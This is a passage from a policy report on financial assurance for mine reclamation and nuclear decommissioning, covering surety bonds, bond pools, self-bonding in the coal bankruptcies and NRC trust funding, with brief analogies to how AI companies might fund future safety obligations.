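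One of them, First Surety Corporation, issued its first bond in March 2006. According to the West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Mining Reclamation Surety Bond Requirements* (2019), it still had no Treasury approval more than 13 years later and was guaranteeing $47.8 million of reclamation. State insurance examiners had made 14 significant findings against it in two examinations, as many as against 21 other insurers combined. It had paid its parent large dividends without the legally required approval, and its capital had fallen below the legal minimum. The environmental department repeatedly reinterpreted the four-year limit, and by 2019 it maintained that the limit did not apply to First Surety.

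Coal operators need bonds to keep mining, so a regulator that rejects a weak surety may also force working mines to close. Regulators are therefore tempted to be lenient with weak sureties as well as with struggling operators.

A surety can also be too important to fail. By March 2021, Indemnity National Insurance Company had issued about $620 million of West Virginia's coal bonds, or 66.9 per cent of the total. The Treasury generally limits a surety's largest single federal bond to a tenth of its capital and surplus, the funds available to absorb losses. Indemnity's limit was $7.25 million, which implies capital and surplus of about $73 million. Its West Virginia coal bonds were more than eight times that amount.

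Sureties normally guarantee far more than they could pay at once, but that ratio is alarming because Indemnity's clients might well fail together. The Legislative Auditor examined the company's 27 largest coal clients in the state, those with at least $4 million in bonds, and found past bankruptcy or other financial trouble at 23 of them. Collateral or reinsurance may have reduced Indemnity's own exposure. Several other states cap how much one surety may guarantee, and the auditor recommended that West Virginia, which had no cap, adopt one.

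### Why bond pools fail in a slump

GAO identified six states with bond pools or similar systems: Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Ohio, Virginia and West Virginia. Typically the operator posts a fixed sum per acre, which may be less than the full cost of reclamation, and pays a fee on each ton of coal into the shared fund. This makes it easier for a small company to open a mine and spreads the cost of an occasional failure across the industry.

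West Virginia's bonds are between $1,000 and $5,000 an acre, and its Special Reclamation Funds cover the rest, mainly from a tax of 27.9 cents a ton. Restoring sites whose permits were forfeited up to August 2019 had cost about $359 million. The bonds on those sites totalled $36 million, or 10 per cent of that cost, and the state had collected only $27 million. Some of these sites probably had bonds at the pre-2001 rate of $1,000 an acre, so current bonds may cover a larger share.

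Low individual bonds weaken an operator's incentive to reclaim the land. An operator facing a reclamation cost of 100 saves 70 by walking away if it forfeits a bond of 10 and suffers other losses of 20. Federal rules say a pool must give operators a "substantial economic incentive" to comply, but GAO notes that the rules do not define the phrase. Maryland avoids much of the problem by requiring a bond for the full estimated cost and using its pool only when that bond is too small. Virginia lets companies pay per-acre fees in place of a full-cost bond, and Virginia Conservation Network's advocacy paper *Reclaiming Coal Mines* (2026) calls the state's pool chronically underfunded.

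Another weakness of pools is that their members' risks are correlated. If a pool covers 100 mines, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and pays $2 million for each failure, its expected payout is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, a balance of $20 million is enough in about 99 years out of 100. But if the coal market slumps one year in ten, each mine might have a 32 per cent chance of failing in a slump and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. The average is still 5 per cent, but a slump brings about 32 failures costing $64 million, so the $20 million runs out about one year in ten.

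A tax on coal output makes this worse, because the pool's income falls when its bills rise. West Virginia had 304 operating mines in 2001 and 162 in 2019. In 2019 an actuary projected that existing permits would cost the state's reclamation funds $497 million over twenty years. The funds held about $190 million in March 2021. A pool of AI companies would face a similar problem, because there are few of them and they sell into the same market.

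#### ERP Environmental Fund

ERP Environmental Fund, a coal company, had bought many of its mines out of the bankruptcy of Patriot Coal. In March 2020 it laid off its entire workforce and abandoned more than 100 permitted sites in West Virginia. The state's environmental department asked a court to appoint a special receiver, an outsider who would take control of the company. Normally the state would have revoked the permits, collected the bonds and paid the remaining cost from its reclamation funds, but the department told the court that mass forfeiture might bankrupt ERP's main surety, Indemnity National, and overwhelm those funds.

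Estimates of ERP's bonds range from $115 million to $125 million. The department put the cost of reclamation at about $230 million, according to *New Suit Claims WVDEP Failed to Inform OSM of Potential SRF Funding Shortfall*, a summary of a later suit by the law firm Jackson Kelly. If Indemnity had paid in full, the funds would have had to cover the remaining $105 million to $115 million. If it had paid nothing, the cost would have exceeded everything the funds held a year later. Indemnity's other clients would also have needed a new surety quickly, and the state would have had no bond to collect for any that failed before finding one.

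A single default could thus break both of the state's layers of protection. The trade site Mining Connection reported that Indemnity agreed to give the receiver $1 million for the first 90 days. By early 2021 ERP had sold some permits and forfeited others, and the remaining 91 had $83 million in bonds. The Legislative Auditor applied the historical figure of 10 per cent and calculated that reclaiming these sites might cost as much as $830 million. This extrapolation is crude, and the department's estimate for ERP's own mines is probably the better guide.

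The receivership gave the state time and kept the surety in business. But it also showed other operators that the state might be unable to afford to collect a large company's bonds all at once, which makes the bonds a weaker deterrent. Indemnity's guarantees of coal reclamation in the state kept growing, from about $450 million in March 2020 to $620 million over the following year, with the department's approval.

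West Virginia also let operators keep mines inactive without bonds covering the full cost of reclamation. A mine can suspend work for a limited period, after which the state's rules generally required a full-cost bond for an extension. The auditor found 61 inactive permits beyond the initial limit, only five of which had such a bond. At the historical rate, the other 56 could cost the funds about $279 million.

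Federal officials told West Virginia in August 2021 that its programme violated federal law, according to Greenwire's *U.S. Interior Dept. orders W.Va. to bolster coal mine cleanup program* (2021). The following spring the governor signed a law creating a mutual insurance company as another source of bonds, with $50 million of state money to start it. Insurance Journal's *WV Governor Signs Bill Creating Mutual Company for Mine Reclamation Costs* (2022) reports that even supporters acknowledged they did not know the full liabilities it would take on. A second provider would reduce dependence on Indemnity, but a mutual whose clients are all West Virginia mines would still be exposed to the same coal slumps.

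Another 2022 law, which OSMRE has approved, requires the department to keep a database of reclamation liabilities, including water treatment. The two main funds held about $224 million at the end of September 2025, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2026). That is less than half of the twenty-year cost the actuary projected in 2019, although the tax on coal still brings in money.

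### What happened when Texas required cover

The coal record shows where the money went after defaults, but not how operators would have behaved without bonds. The 2001 Texas insurance rule provides better evidence about behavior because it gave small oil and gas drillers much more reason to change than large ones, so the two groups can be compared.

Boomhower used state administrative records to track production, firms' exits from the industry and environmental outcomes. Firms renewed their licences in different months, which helps separate the rule's effect from that of an oil-price change affecting all firms at once. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* includes monthly counts of firms due for renewal and further checks on which firms left, survived and entered.

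The departures are as informative as the fall in small drillers' violations, because the small firms with the worst records were the ones that left. If the rule had simply punished small size, careful and careless small firms should have left at similar rates. Insurers helped sort the firms by basing premiums partly on a driller's safety history, as the American Economic Association explains.

The rule drove out some small firms, although larger firms took up most of the lost production. Boomhower also found a fall in high-cost production. That production may have cost society more than it was worth, since some of the wells were probably profitable only because their owners did not have to cover the damage they might cause.

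This answers only part of the objection. Insurers also charged according to a driller's ability to pay for damage, so a careful firm could face a high premium just because it had little capital. Industry-wide averages cannot rule out that some such firms closed. Firms that stay also bear the cost of the capital that bonds tie up, even if they never have an accident. Texas also had many larger producers ready to take over the wells. In an industry with only a few firms, each departure could do more harm.

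Oil companies still abandoned wells after their conduct improved. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* describes a wave of abandonment during the pandemic, when 31 oil companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year. The state regulator was collecting bonds, but it based the amounts on how many wells a company had. Plugging costs vary widely from well to well, so a company whose wells were expensive to plug could owe far more than its bond would cover.

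## Self-bonds and parent guarantees

Until 2016, the largest US coal companies covered much of their reclamation obligations with self-bonds. A self-bonded company avoided paying a surety's premium and could still use its assets as collateral for loans. The self-bond is the instrument most like an AI company's pledge of future safety spending, because both depend on the company's own finances, but a regulator can at least enforce a self-bond in court.

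### The tests for a self-bond

The Code of Federal Regulations sets minimum tests, and states may add to them or refuse self-bonds altogether. The applicant must have operated continuously for five years and have one of the following:

- a rating of A or better from Moody's or Standard & Poor's on its most recent bond issue;
- a tangible net worth of at least $10 million (assets minus liabilities, leaving out intangibles such as goodwill);
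- fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million, counting plant and equipment but not land or unmined coal.

A company without the rating must also keep its total liabilities to no more than 2.5 times its net worth. Its current assets, roughly those it can turn into cash within a year, must be at least 1.2 times the debts due in that period. No applicant's self-bonds may exceed 25 per cent of its tangible net worth in the United States. GAO notes that this cap is hard to check because a state might not know about a company's self-bonds in other states.

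A company that stops qualifying must tell the regulator immediately and post another kind of bond within 90 days. Otherwise it has to stop mining and reclaim the site.

An earlier and much stricter federal rule, from 1979, made the company pledge property worth at least as much as the bond and capped self-bonds at a sixth of net worth. Industry groups sued, and OSMRE settled. Its *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983) then dropped the pledge. One commenter called the new tests "foolhardy" because a company could pass them without owning any assets free of other claims. The commenter cited the Blue Coal Company, which had gone bankrupt and would probably have passed.

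OSMRE conceded that if a self-bonded company went bankrupt, the regulator would probably be an unsecured creditor, paid after lenders with collateral. It expected regulators to see trouble in the financial ratios early enough to demand a replacement while the company could still buy a surety bond. It also wanted tests that regulators could apply without employing financial experts.

### Why the guarantee fails in a slump

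A hypothetical company has assets of 1,400 and liabilities of 1,000. It owes 700 to lenders with collateral and 300 to everyone else, including 100 for reclamation, which it has self-bonded. Its net worth is 400, so it just meets both the 2.5 ratio and the 25 per cent cap. A coal slump then cuts its assets to 760.

| | Normal market | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Company's assets | 1,400 | 760 |
| Debt to lenders with collateral | 700 | 700 |
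| Left for the other creditors' claims of 300 | 700 | 60 |
| Regulator's recovery on a self-bond of 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Regulator's recovery on a surety bond of 100, if the surety is sound | 100 | 100 |

The regulator needs the money in a slump, when the self-bond is worth 20. In a normal market the company can do the work itself, so the regulator has no need to collect. If a slump comes one year in ten, the self-bond is worth 92 on average, almost as much as the surety bond, but that average mostly reflects years when the regulator doesn't need the money. If the company's assets lost half their value, the lenders would take everything and the self-bond would be worth nothing.

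Falls of that size do happen. *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding* (Cohn, 2018), a report for a network of western community groups that campaigns against the practice, notes that Peabody Energy cut its valuation of its land and coal by 63 per cent after its bankruptcy. The company had not used the lower figures in its earlier applications to self-bond.

A self-bond also gives the company less reason to finish reclamation early, because finishing saves it no premium and frees no collateral. OSMRE acknowledged this weaker incentive in 2016.

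### Alpha, Arch and Peabody

The three largest US coal companies filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016, as natural gas undercut coal and demand from China fell. All three filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts.

In May 2015, Wyoming's Department of Environmental Quality found that Alpha Natural Resources no longer passed the tests for self-bonding. It ordered the company to replace $411 million of self-bonds on two mines, Belle Ayr and Eagle Butte. Brown (2016) reports that Alpha sued, a judge postponed the case so the two sides could negotiate, and Alpha filed for bankruptcy four days later. According to Cohn, Alpha's filing cited the demands from Wyoming and West Virginia to replace its self-bonds.

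In September Wyoming agreed to let Alpha keep mining without a valid bond. In return the state received a "superpriority" claim, which would put it ahead of other creditors for the first $61 million if Alpha went into liquidation. The state's claim to the other $350 million kept its lower rank, as Wyoming Public Media's *WY & Alpha Reach Agreement On Clean-Up Debt* (2015) explains. Alpha also had to continue reclamation under its existing plans.

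By contrast, Wyoming still considered Arch Coal eligible for self-bonding when the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2016. The state had re-approved its self-bonds four months earlier, according to the American Geosciences Institute (2016). Yet Arch Coal's liabilities at the end of 2014 were 4.05 times its net worth, above the limit of 2.5. Its $485.5 million of self-bonds also exceeded the cap, at about 29 per cent of that net worth.

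Arch could continue to self-bond because its guarantor was a subsidiary, Arch Western Resources, and the rules told the regulator to assess the guarantor's accounts. *Citizen complaint and request for inspection and enforcement action* (Western Organization of Resource Councils and Powder River Basin Resource Council, 2015) pointed out that Arch Western had pledged its assets as collateral for Arch Coal's debts. The subsidiary could therefore look sound while its parent's lenders had first claim on its assets. Peabody also used a subsidiary as guarantor in this way.

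OSMRE loosened the rules in 1988, when it let companies other than a parent guarantee a self-bond for the first time. The change followed a petition about coal companies that could not afford their bonds (OSMRE 1986), so it opened self-bonding to some of the companies least suited to it. OSMRE officials told GAO that even a regulator that knew a parent was in trouble would find it hard to refuse a subsidiary that passed the financial test.

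OSMRE's *Petition To Initiate Rulemaking* (2016), a decision on a request for tighter rules, found that some companies had used year-old accounts to help them qualify just months before bankruptcy. Companies had also used the same small set of assets to back several liabilities at once.

Arch told the bankruptcy court that full security would take more than 80 per cent of its available cash and credit. Wyoming Public Media's *WY & Arch Coal Strike Deal On Cleanup Liabilities* (2016) describes a compromise that provided $75 million for reclamation and another $17 million for four inactive sites, and barred the state from acting against Arch over its bonds.

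Peabody filed for bankruptcy in April 2016 with $1.14 billion of self-bonds in four states. Barba (2016), in *Peabody Reaches Deal With Regulators On Outstanding Reclamation Obligations*, reports that the company told the court it could not keep its mines running if it had to secure the full amount. Rucinski and Christie (2016), in *Peabody Gets U.S. Court Approval For Clean-Up Deals, Executive Bonuses*, report that in August the court approved agreements under which Wyoming would receive $127 million, New Mexico $32 million and Indiana $17 million if Peabody abandoned its obligations during the bankruptcy.

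| Company | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Security during bankruptcy | Share secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch | $485.5 million | $92 million, including the inactive sites | 19% |
| Peabody | $727 million | $127 million | 17% |

Alpha's self-bonds of $411 million in Wyoming and $244 million in West Virginia, Arch's $485.5 million and Peabody's $1.14 billion add up to $2.28 billion. Published totals for the three companies are close to this sum. Cohn's total in 2018 was $2.3 billion, and Rucinski (2016), in *Arch Coal Ends Self-Bonding, Agrees to Fund Future Mine Cleanups*, put it at $2.2 billion in September 2016.

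The higher figure of $3.6 billion comes from a May 2016 Reuters report by Rucker and Rucinski. That same week, an OSMRE notice put all self-bonds nationwide at $3.86 billion and the bankrupt companies' share at just over $2.4 billion. In August, Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* put the national total at $3.6 billion as of July. The Reuters report probably attributed the national total to the three companies, so $2.3 billion is the better figure for them.

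### The regulator's bind

If a regulator makes a struggling company replace its self-bond, the company has to tie up cash as collateral, which may cause the bankruptcy the regulator wanted protection from.

Suppose reclamation will cost 400 and an unsecured promise is worth nothing in liquidation. If demanding a full bond creates a 50% chance of liquidation, the public's expected loss is 200. If the regulator instead takes security for 60 and waits, leaving 340 unsecured, and the chance of liquidation is 25%, the expected loss is 85. Waiting is better with these invented numbers. Wyoming reasoned similarly when it told OSMRE that the Alpha agreement kept reclamation going and avoided litigation that might have pushed the company closer to liquidation.

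The trouble is that companies can do this sum too, and if they expect the regulator to wait, the 90-day deadline loses its force.

Regulators have more options before a company is in severe financial trouble. Cohn reports that Cloud Peak Energy, which had not gone bankrupt, replaced its Wyoming self-bonds with surety bonds in 2016. It had to put up collateral worth 15 per cent of the bonds, a share that fell to 5.5 per cent about fifteen months later.

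Audubon's *Here's the Ugly Mess Coal's Decline Could Leave Behind* reports that West Virginia barred Alpha from disturbing new land, except to help reclamation, until it replaced its self-bonds. This kept the unsecured obligation from growing but did not require all the money at once.

### What happened to the promises

All three companies replaced their Wyoming self-bonds as they left bankruptcy. Alpha did so about 17 months after the state's original order. Its lenders had set up Contura Energy to buy the Wyoming mines, and the sale required the transfer of federal coal leases. The Casper Star-Tribune's *Contura Acquires Wyoming Assets After Alpha's Bankruptcy Emergence* reports that the Department of the Interior threatened to block the transfer unless the self-bonds were replaced. The government regained leverage because the companies needed its approval.

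Alpha kept older mines in West Virginia and for a time continued to self-bond there. Its federal settlement committed it to spend $109 million on reclamation by 2025, plus half of its free cash flow until it met its obligations. Hals (2016) reports in *Alpha Natural Resources Reaches Deal with U.S. to Exit Bankruptcy, Clean-Up Mines* that Contura was to add $100 million. The arrangement still depended heavily on the future income of a financially weak company.

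Arch at first resisted replacing its self-bonds, but its reorganisation plan required it to replace them all within 15 days of taking effect. When Peabody left bankruptcy in April 2017, it replaced all its self-bonds with about $1.26 billion in surety bonds and a place in Indiana's bond pool, according to Jones Day (2017), the law firm that represented it. Sureties asked for less cash collateral than Peabody's managers had expected. Peabody's earlier warning to the court may still have been sincere, since by 2017 the company was shedding debt and the coal market had improved.

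The public does not appear to have paid for reclamation under the three companies' Wyoming self-bonds, but it carried a large risk without compensation. At an annual charge of 2.5 per cent, a surety bond for Alpha's $411 million would have cost about $10 million a year, and a surety would probably have charged more to a company close to bankruptcy. The security that replaced the self-bonds covered only the sum Wyoming required, and the state had recently adopted policies to lower its cost estimates, according to the Wyoming Mining Association's *Bankruptcy Court Approves Alpha Natural Resources Bankruptcy Plan, Ends Self-Bonding*.

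### The industry's defence

The National Mining Association's *Environmental Groups Fabricate a Problem to Justify an Agenda* (2016) claims that no coal company had tried to abandon its reclamation during or because of bankruptcy. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the bankrupt Utah operator whose bond the state had to collect, but it fits the conduct of the three large companies in Wyoming, which kept mining and eventually provided outside security.

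The three reorganisations are weak evidence that self-bonds are safe, because each company found lenders willing to keep it operating. If one had been liquidated, Wyoming would have had priority for less than a fifth of what it was owed.

The association also argues that bankruptcy law forbids governments to discriminate against companies that have been bankrupt. This argument bears on the petition OSMRE was considering, which would have excluded companies with a bankruptcy in the previous five years, but it has less force against ending self-bonds for everyone. Other opponents of tighter rules told OSMRE that moving the liability to sureties would further strain a weak coal market. Greg Conrad, who led the association of state mining regulators, warned that replacing so many self-bonds at once could use up surety capacity that other coal companies needed.

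Self-bonds are easier to justify when the company is financially strong. Most of the companies still self-bonding in four western states in 2018 were electricity producers, and they generally had good credit ratings. Their self-bonds totalled $577 million, so surety bonds at 2.5 per cent would have cost them about $14 million a year to guard against failures that may never happen. But companies this strong should be able to buy bonds easily, as the Bureau of Land Management argued in 2001 when it ended self-bonding for hardrock mines on federal land.

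### Reform and retreat

In August 2016 OSMRE advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds until the coal market stabilised, and the following month it agreed to write stricter rules. The Interior Department withdrew the advice in October 2017 and said it was reconsidering whether new rules were necessary.

GAO recommended in March 2018 that Congress end self-bonding for coal. Only Congress can end it nationwide, because the 1977 Act lets each state decide whether to allow it. A House bill to end it did not get past committee in 2024. In February 2026, GAO reported that Congress had passed no such law and that GAO could find no bill on the subject in the current Congress.

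Self-bonding had already shrunk without a new law, from $3.86 billion nationwide in May 2016 to about $1.2 billion in 2017, mostly because of the three bankruptcies. Virginia had stopped accepting self-bonds, and in 2018 Wyoming was considering tougher tests. But a state that allows self-bonds can accept new ones when coal companies recover, and the Associated Press' *Peabody to End Self-Bonds, For Now* described Wyoming's long debate as settled "at least for now".

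In February 2026 OSMRE loosened its oversight of state programmes. When residents report a possible violation, OSMRE can send the state a "ten-day notice", which gives the state ten days to act or explain why it should not. The new rule requires residents to notify the state as well and lets OSMRE consult state officials informally, with no fixed time limit, before deciding whether to send a notice.

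The rule restores a process from 2020. Under that process, OSMRE issued notices less than 17 per cent of the time, compared with over 56 per cent under the 2024 rule being replaced, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *OSMRE Finalized Rule Reverting Ten-Day Notice Process to 2020 Framework* (2026). Some of the notices that OSMRE didn't issue may have been unnecessary because the state had already acted. But outside pressure matters most when a state regulator has its own reasons to be lenient, as Wyoming did in 2015.

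### The NRC's parent company guarantee

The NRC also accepts promises without collateral, but under stricter conditions. eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 30* lets a parent company guarantee decommissioning costs if it passes one of two tests. The first test, based on the parent's accounts, requires it to meet two of three ratios: liabilities below 2.0 times net worth, current assets above 1.5 times current liabilities, and yearly cash earnings above a tenth of liabilities. The parent's tangible net worth and working capital must also each be at least six times the sum it guarantees.

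The second test requires a bond rating of at least BBB (Baa from Moody's), lower than the A that coal companies need, and total net worth of at least six times the guarantee. Both tests also require at least $21 million in tangible net worth and US assets that either make up most of the parent's total assets or cover the cost six times over. The parent cannot count the value of the nuclear plant itself.

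Several of these duties address problems that regulators met in coal:

- The parent must pass the test again every year. If it fails, the plant's licensee must provide other assurance within 120 days of the end of that financial year.
- An independent accountant must assess whether obligations missing from the parent's balance sheet could harm its ability to pay. A review like this might have exposed Arch Western's pledge of its assets for Arch Coal's debts.
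- A parent that wants to cancel must give 120 days' notice. If the licensee finds no replacement within 90 days, the parent must supply one.
- The licensee must set up a standby trust in advance. If the parent becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy, the NRC can declare the whole sum due to the trust immediately.

Even so, the annual test can be slow to detect a decline. If a parent's finances collapse in the first week of its financial year, the licensee could be without sound assurance for almost 16 months before the replacement deadline. The coal rule sets an earlier deadline because its 90 days begin when the company stops qualifying, but Alpha's case shows that a short deadline can achieve little.

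The higher net worth requirement helps less than it seems to. Suppose a parent guarantees 100 and just passes the NRC's test, with net worth of 600, liabilities of almost 1,200 and assets of almost 1,800. Suppose also that lenders with collateral hold 70 per cent of its debt, as in the coal example. If its assets fall by the same percentage as the coal company's, the regulator recovers about 38 instead of 20. The guarantee becomes worthless if assets fall by about 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the coal company.

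The standby trust does not solve this problem either, because it can stay empty until the parent is already in financial trouble. The NRC can then demand immediate payment, but the parent may have little money left.

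## Nuclear decommissioning trusts and how they fill up

Most reactor owners rely on trusts that already hold money. At the end of 2024, the trusts for the 94 operating US reactors held about $84 billion, and the trusts for 23 closed reactors held another $11.5 billion, according to the NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (2026). If an owner fails on the day its plant closes, the money is still in the trust. The amount depends on how long the plant ran, how much the owner paid in and what the investments earned.

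### Paying at the start or year by year

Nuclear plant owners can set money aside in two main ways under 10 CFR 50.75(e), part of the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*. They can prepay, depositing the money before the plant starts up or before the licence passes to a new owner, or they can pay regularly into an external sinking fund over the plant's life. Either way, the money must be in an account separate from the owner's other assets and outside the administrative control of the owner and its affiliates. By the plant's expected closing date, the account must hold enough to pay for decommissioning.

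The rule also accepts parent company guarantees, insurance, letters of credit and surety bonds. A surety that declines to renew its bond must give 90 days' notice. If the owner then fails to find an acceptable replacement within 30 days, the surety must pay the full amount into a trust before the bond expires, without proof of default. An owner can also use contracts in which its electricity customers agree to pay for decommissioning whether or not the reactor runs. A federal agency that owns a reactor need only state that it will obtain the money when necessary.

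Only owners with a secure income may rely on a sinking fund alone. They include utilities whose regulators set electricity rates high enough to recover the cost of decommissioning, and public bodies and cooperatives that set such rates themselves. An owner also qualifies if the money comes from a "non-bypassable charge", a fee that customers pay whichever company supplies their power.

This restriction exists because a half-full sinking fund is still partly a promise to pay later. A regulated utility can ask its state commission to add the missing money to customers' bills, even after the plant has closed. A company that sells power at the market price can't do this, because a closed plant sells nothing and customers can buy elsewhere.

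A regulator may accept an underfunded trust if the owner has a secure source of income. At the end of 2024, the fund for Peach Bottom 1, a closed reactor in Pennsylvania, held $179 million, and the remaining work was expected to cost $259 million, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2*. The NRC accepted the shortfall because the owner can have a non-bypassable charge raised to cover it.

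### When plants moved into competitive markets

Until the late 1990s, the NRC left the timing of deposits largely to state commissions, which reviewed utilities' contributions whenever they set electricity rates. States then began opening power generation to competition, and some utilities sold their reactors to companies with no captive customers. NRC (1997) proposed that an owner without rate regulation or a guaranteed income should provide a guarantee for the full estimated cost of decommissioning. The final rule, NRC (1998), also made owners report regularly on their funds and let them count some future earnings on those funds. By 2009, about 36 per cent of US reactors belonged wholly or partly to companies outside the traditional rate-regulated system, according to the NRC's *2009 Summary of Decommissioning Funding Status Reports for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009).

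Because a plant's licence cannot be transferred without the NRC's consent, the agency could insist on a full fund when a plant was sold. Many sales included "top-off payments", lump sums that replaced years of instalments from customers. An AI company is in the same position as plant owners in competitive markets, since no regulator would let it bill customers later for safety work it had failed to save for.

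The rules are looser for utilities. The NRC does not require a sinking fund to follow a fixed schedule of deposits. *Assuring the Availability of Funds for Decommissioning Nuclear Reactors* (2003), the NRC's guide, recommended adjusting contributions at least every two years for owners without a secure income, but only every six years for utilities with regulated rates. This flexibility saves utilities from reopening their rates after every bad year in the stock market. It also lets them put off deposits, so NRC staff check whether planned contributions rise steeply in the plant's last years.

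### The level annual payment

Suppose an owner must have *L* in *n* years and pays the same amount *A* at the end of each year into a fund that earns a real return of *r*. The last payment earns nothing, the one before it earns a year's return, and the first earns *n* − 1 years of returns. The final balance *S* is

*S* = *A* + *A*(1 + *r*) + … + *A*(1 + *r*)^(*n* − 1).

Multiplying both sides by (1 + *r*) and subtracting the original equation cancels every term except two, which leaves *rS* = *A*(1 + *r*)^*n* − *A*. Setting *S* equal to *L* and solving for *A* gives

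*A* = *L* · *r* / ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1).

For a liability of $1 billion in 40 years at 2 per cent, the payment is

*A* = $1,000 million × 0.02 / (1.02^40 − 1) = $20 million / 1.208 = $16.56 million a year.

The owner pays in about $662 million over the 40 years, and investment returns supply the other $338 million. These sums are in constant prices, so the actual payment would rise each year with inflation.

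If the plant closes in year 25, the fund holds $16.56 million × (1.02^25 − 1) / 0.02 = $530 million, a shortfall of $470 million. The plant has run for 62.5 per cent of its planned life, but the fund has reached only 53 per cent of its target, because it would have earned more in the later years, when its balance was larger.

The table compares the two methods for a plant that costs $1 billion to dismantle, with work starting as soon as it closes. An owner that prepays can count future earnings too, so at 2% a year for 40 years it would deposit $1 billion / 1.02^40, or $453 million, before start-up.

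| Year of closure | Sinking fund, $ million | Shortfall | Prepaid fund, $ million | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181 | 819 | 552 | 448 |
| 20 | 402 | 598 | 673 | 327 |
| 25 | 530 | 470 | 743 | 257 |
| 30 | 672 | 328 | 820 | 180 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Prepayment nearly halves the shortfall in year 25, but the owner would have to deposit the whole $1 billion at the start to be safe against closure at any time.

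Burns and colleagues disputed that prepayment helps at all when a regulated plant closes early. They assumed that a utility would borrow the money for its deposit and repay the debt from customers' bills. If the state commission lets it keep charging customers after the closure, the utility can borrow against that income whether or not it has prepaid. If the commission refuses, a utility that has prepaid still owes its lenders. The commission's decision therefore determines whether customers or investors bear the loss, with or without prepayment. Prepayment does put the money in the trust in advance, which matters most when an owner has no customers to bill and might go bankrupt.

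The funds for two new reactors in Georgia, Vogtle 3 and 4, have barely begun to fill. At the end of 2024 Vogtle 3 had $39 million and Vogtle 4 had $24 million, against a minimum of $549 million each, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees*. The NRC counts both as adequately funded because their projected balances at closure are around $1 billion. At a real return of 2 per cent, Vogtle 3's current balance would grow to only about $80 million over its remaining 37 years. Nearly all of the projected balance has to come from future payments and what they earn.

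### The 2 per cent credit

The NRC generally lets owners count future earnings of up to 2 per cent a year above inflation. According to NRC (1997), agency staff proposed this rate for the whole period from the collection of the money to the end of decommissioning. Under the present rule, an owner that uses the NRC's formula can count earnings until the plant closes, plus partial credit for earnings during dismantling if that begins straight away. An owner whose site-specific estimate describes a period of storage can also count earnings during storage and dismantling.

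A higher assumed return makes a fund look better funded without adding any money to it. Suppose the plant with $530 million in its fund in year 25 runs until year 40 as planned. At 2 per cent, the fund will grow to $714 million by then, so the owner still has to pay in enough to make up $286 million. At an assumed 5 per cent, it would grow to about $1.1 billion, so the owner could report a surplus and stop paying. If the fund then earned only 2 per cent, the $286 million gap would appear at closure, when the plant no longer had any revenue.

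The error can also build up from the first year. An owner that assumes a 4 per cent return needs to pay in only $10.5 million a year instead of $16.6 million. If the fund earns 2 per cent, it reaches $636 million in year 40, which is $364 million short of its target.

Assuming too low a return is also costly. If the owner pays $16.56 million a year and the fund earns 4 per cent, it ends with almost $1.6 billion, and customers have paid far more than the work requires. This is one reason for the only exception to the limit, which lets a rate-setting authority approve a higher assumed return. If the fund then earns less than assumed, the authority can raise customers' bills to cover the shortfall. An owner in a competitive market has nobody to cover it, so the case for a cautious rate is stronger.

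During the 2009 shortfalls, industry officials called a return of 6 per cent a year a reasonable long-term goal, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. If they meant before inflation, 3 per cent inflation would reduce the return to about 2.9 per cent, not far above the NRC's limit. A real return of 6 per cent would have been very optimistic for money that an owner may need on a fixed date.

### The shortfalls of 2008

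After share prices fell in 2008, 27 of the 104 operating reactors lacked adequate decommissioning funding at the end of the year, with a combined shortfall of more than $2.4 billion. An NRC official wrote in a memo quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NRC to send shortfall letters to 30 atomic plants* (2009) that normally only four or five plants fell short.

| Owner | Reactors | Short of funds | Average fall in trust balance since end of 2006 |
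|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 67 | 9 | 11% |
| Competitive companies | 28 | 16 | 18% |
| Mixed ownership | 9 | 2 | 15% |
| All | 104 | 27 | 13% |

More than half of the competitive companies' reactors were underfunded, compared with about one in eight of the utilities'. Utilities could count payments they still planned to collect from customers, but competitive owners had to have enough already, after allowing for the 2 per cent credit, so a fall in the market could suddenly leave them short. Even so, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that sets its own rates, owned six of the underfunded reactors and was short by $633 million.

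Lower contributions and rising dismantling costs weakened the trusts, along with falling share prices. Contributions had averaged $1.5 billion a year before 2003 but fell to about $562 million in 2008. They fell because owners had made top-off payments when plants changed hands, licence extensions had spread contributions over more years, and earlier rises in share prices had allowed owners to pay less. NRC staff thought the trusts had coped with a similar market fall between 2000 and 2002 because contributions were higher then. The Associated Press' *NRC looks at nuke plant shutdown fund* (2009) reports that over two years, estimates of dismantling costs rose by more than $4.6 billion while the funds lost $4.4 billion in the stock market.

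By early September 2009 every owner with a shortfall had given the NRC a plan for closing it. The agency lets owners close a shortfall through new deposits, a parent company guarantee or growth in the fund, but they must do so by their next biennial report. Most of the recovery probably came from rising markets. Callan, an investment consultancy that surveys the trusts, counted $64 billion in them in 2016. The NRC's total for the end of 2008 was $31.3 billion, but it covered only operating reactors and radiological work. Eight years of contributions at the 2008 rate would have added $4.5 billion.

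Parent company guarantees were the more doubtful remedy for a shortfall, because a guarantee contains no money to invest. According to an NRC response to comments, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that owners could reduce the guarantee to account for future investment earnings. A parent could then cover a gap of $100 million in 20 years by guaranteeing $67 million today, because $67 million invested at 2 per cent a year would grow to $100 million. But when the plant closed, the parent would still owe only $67 million unless it had promised to raise the amount.

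### The funds today

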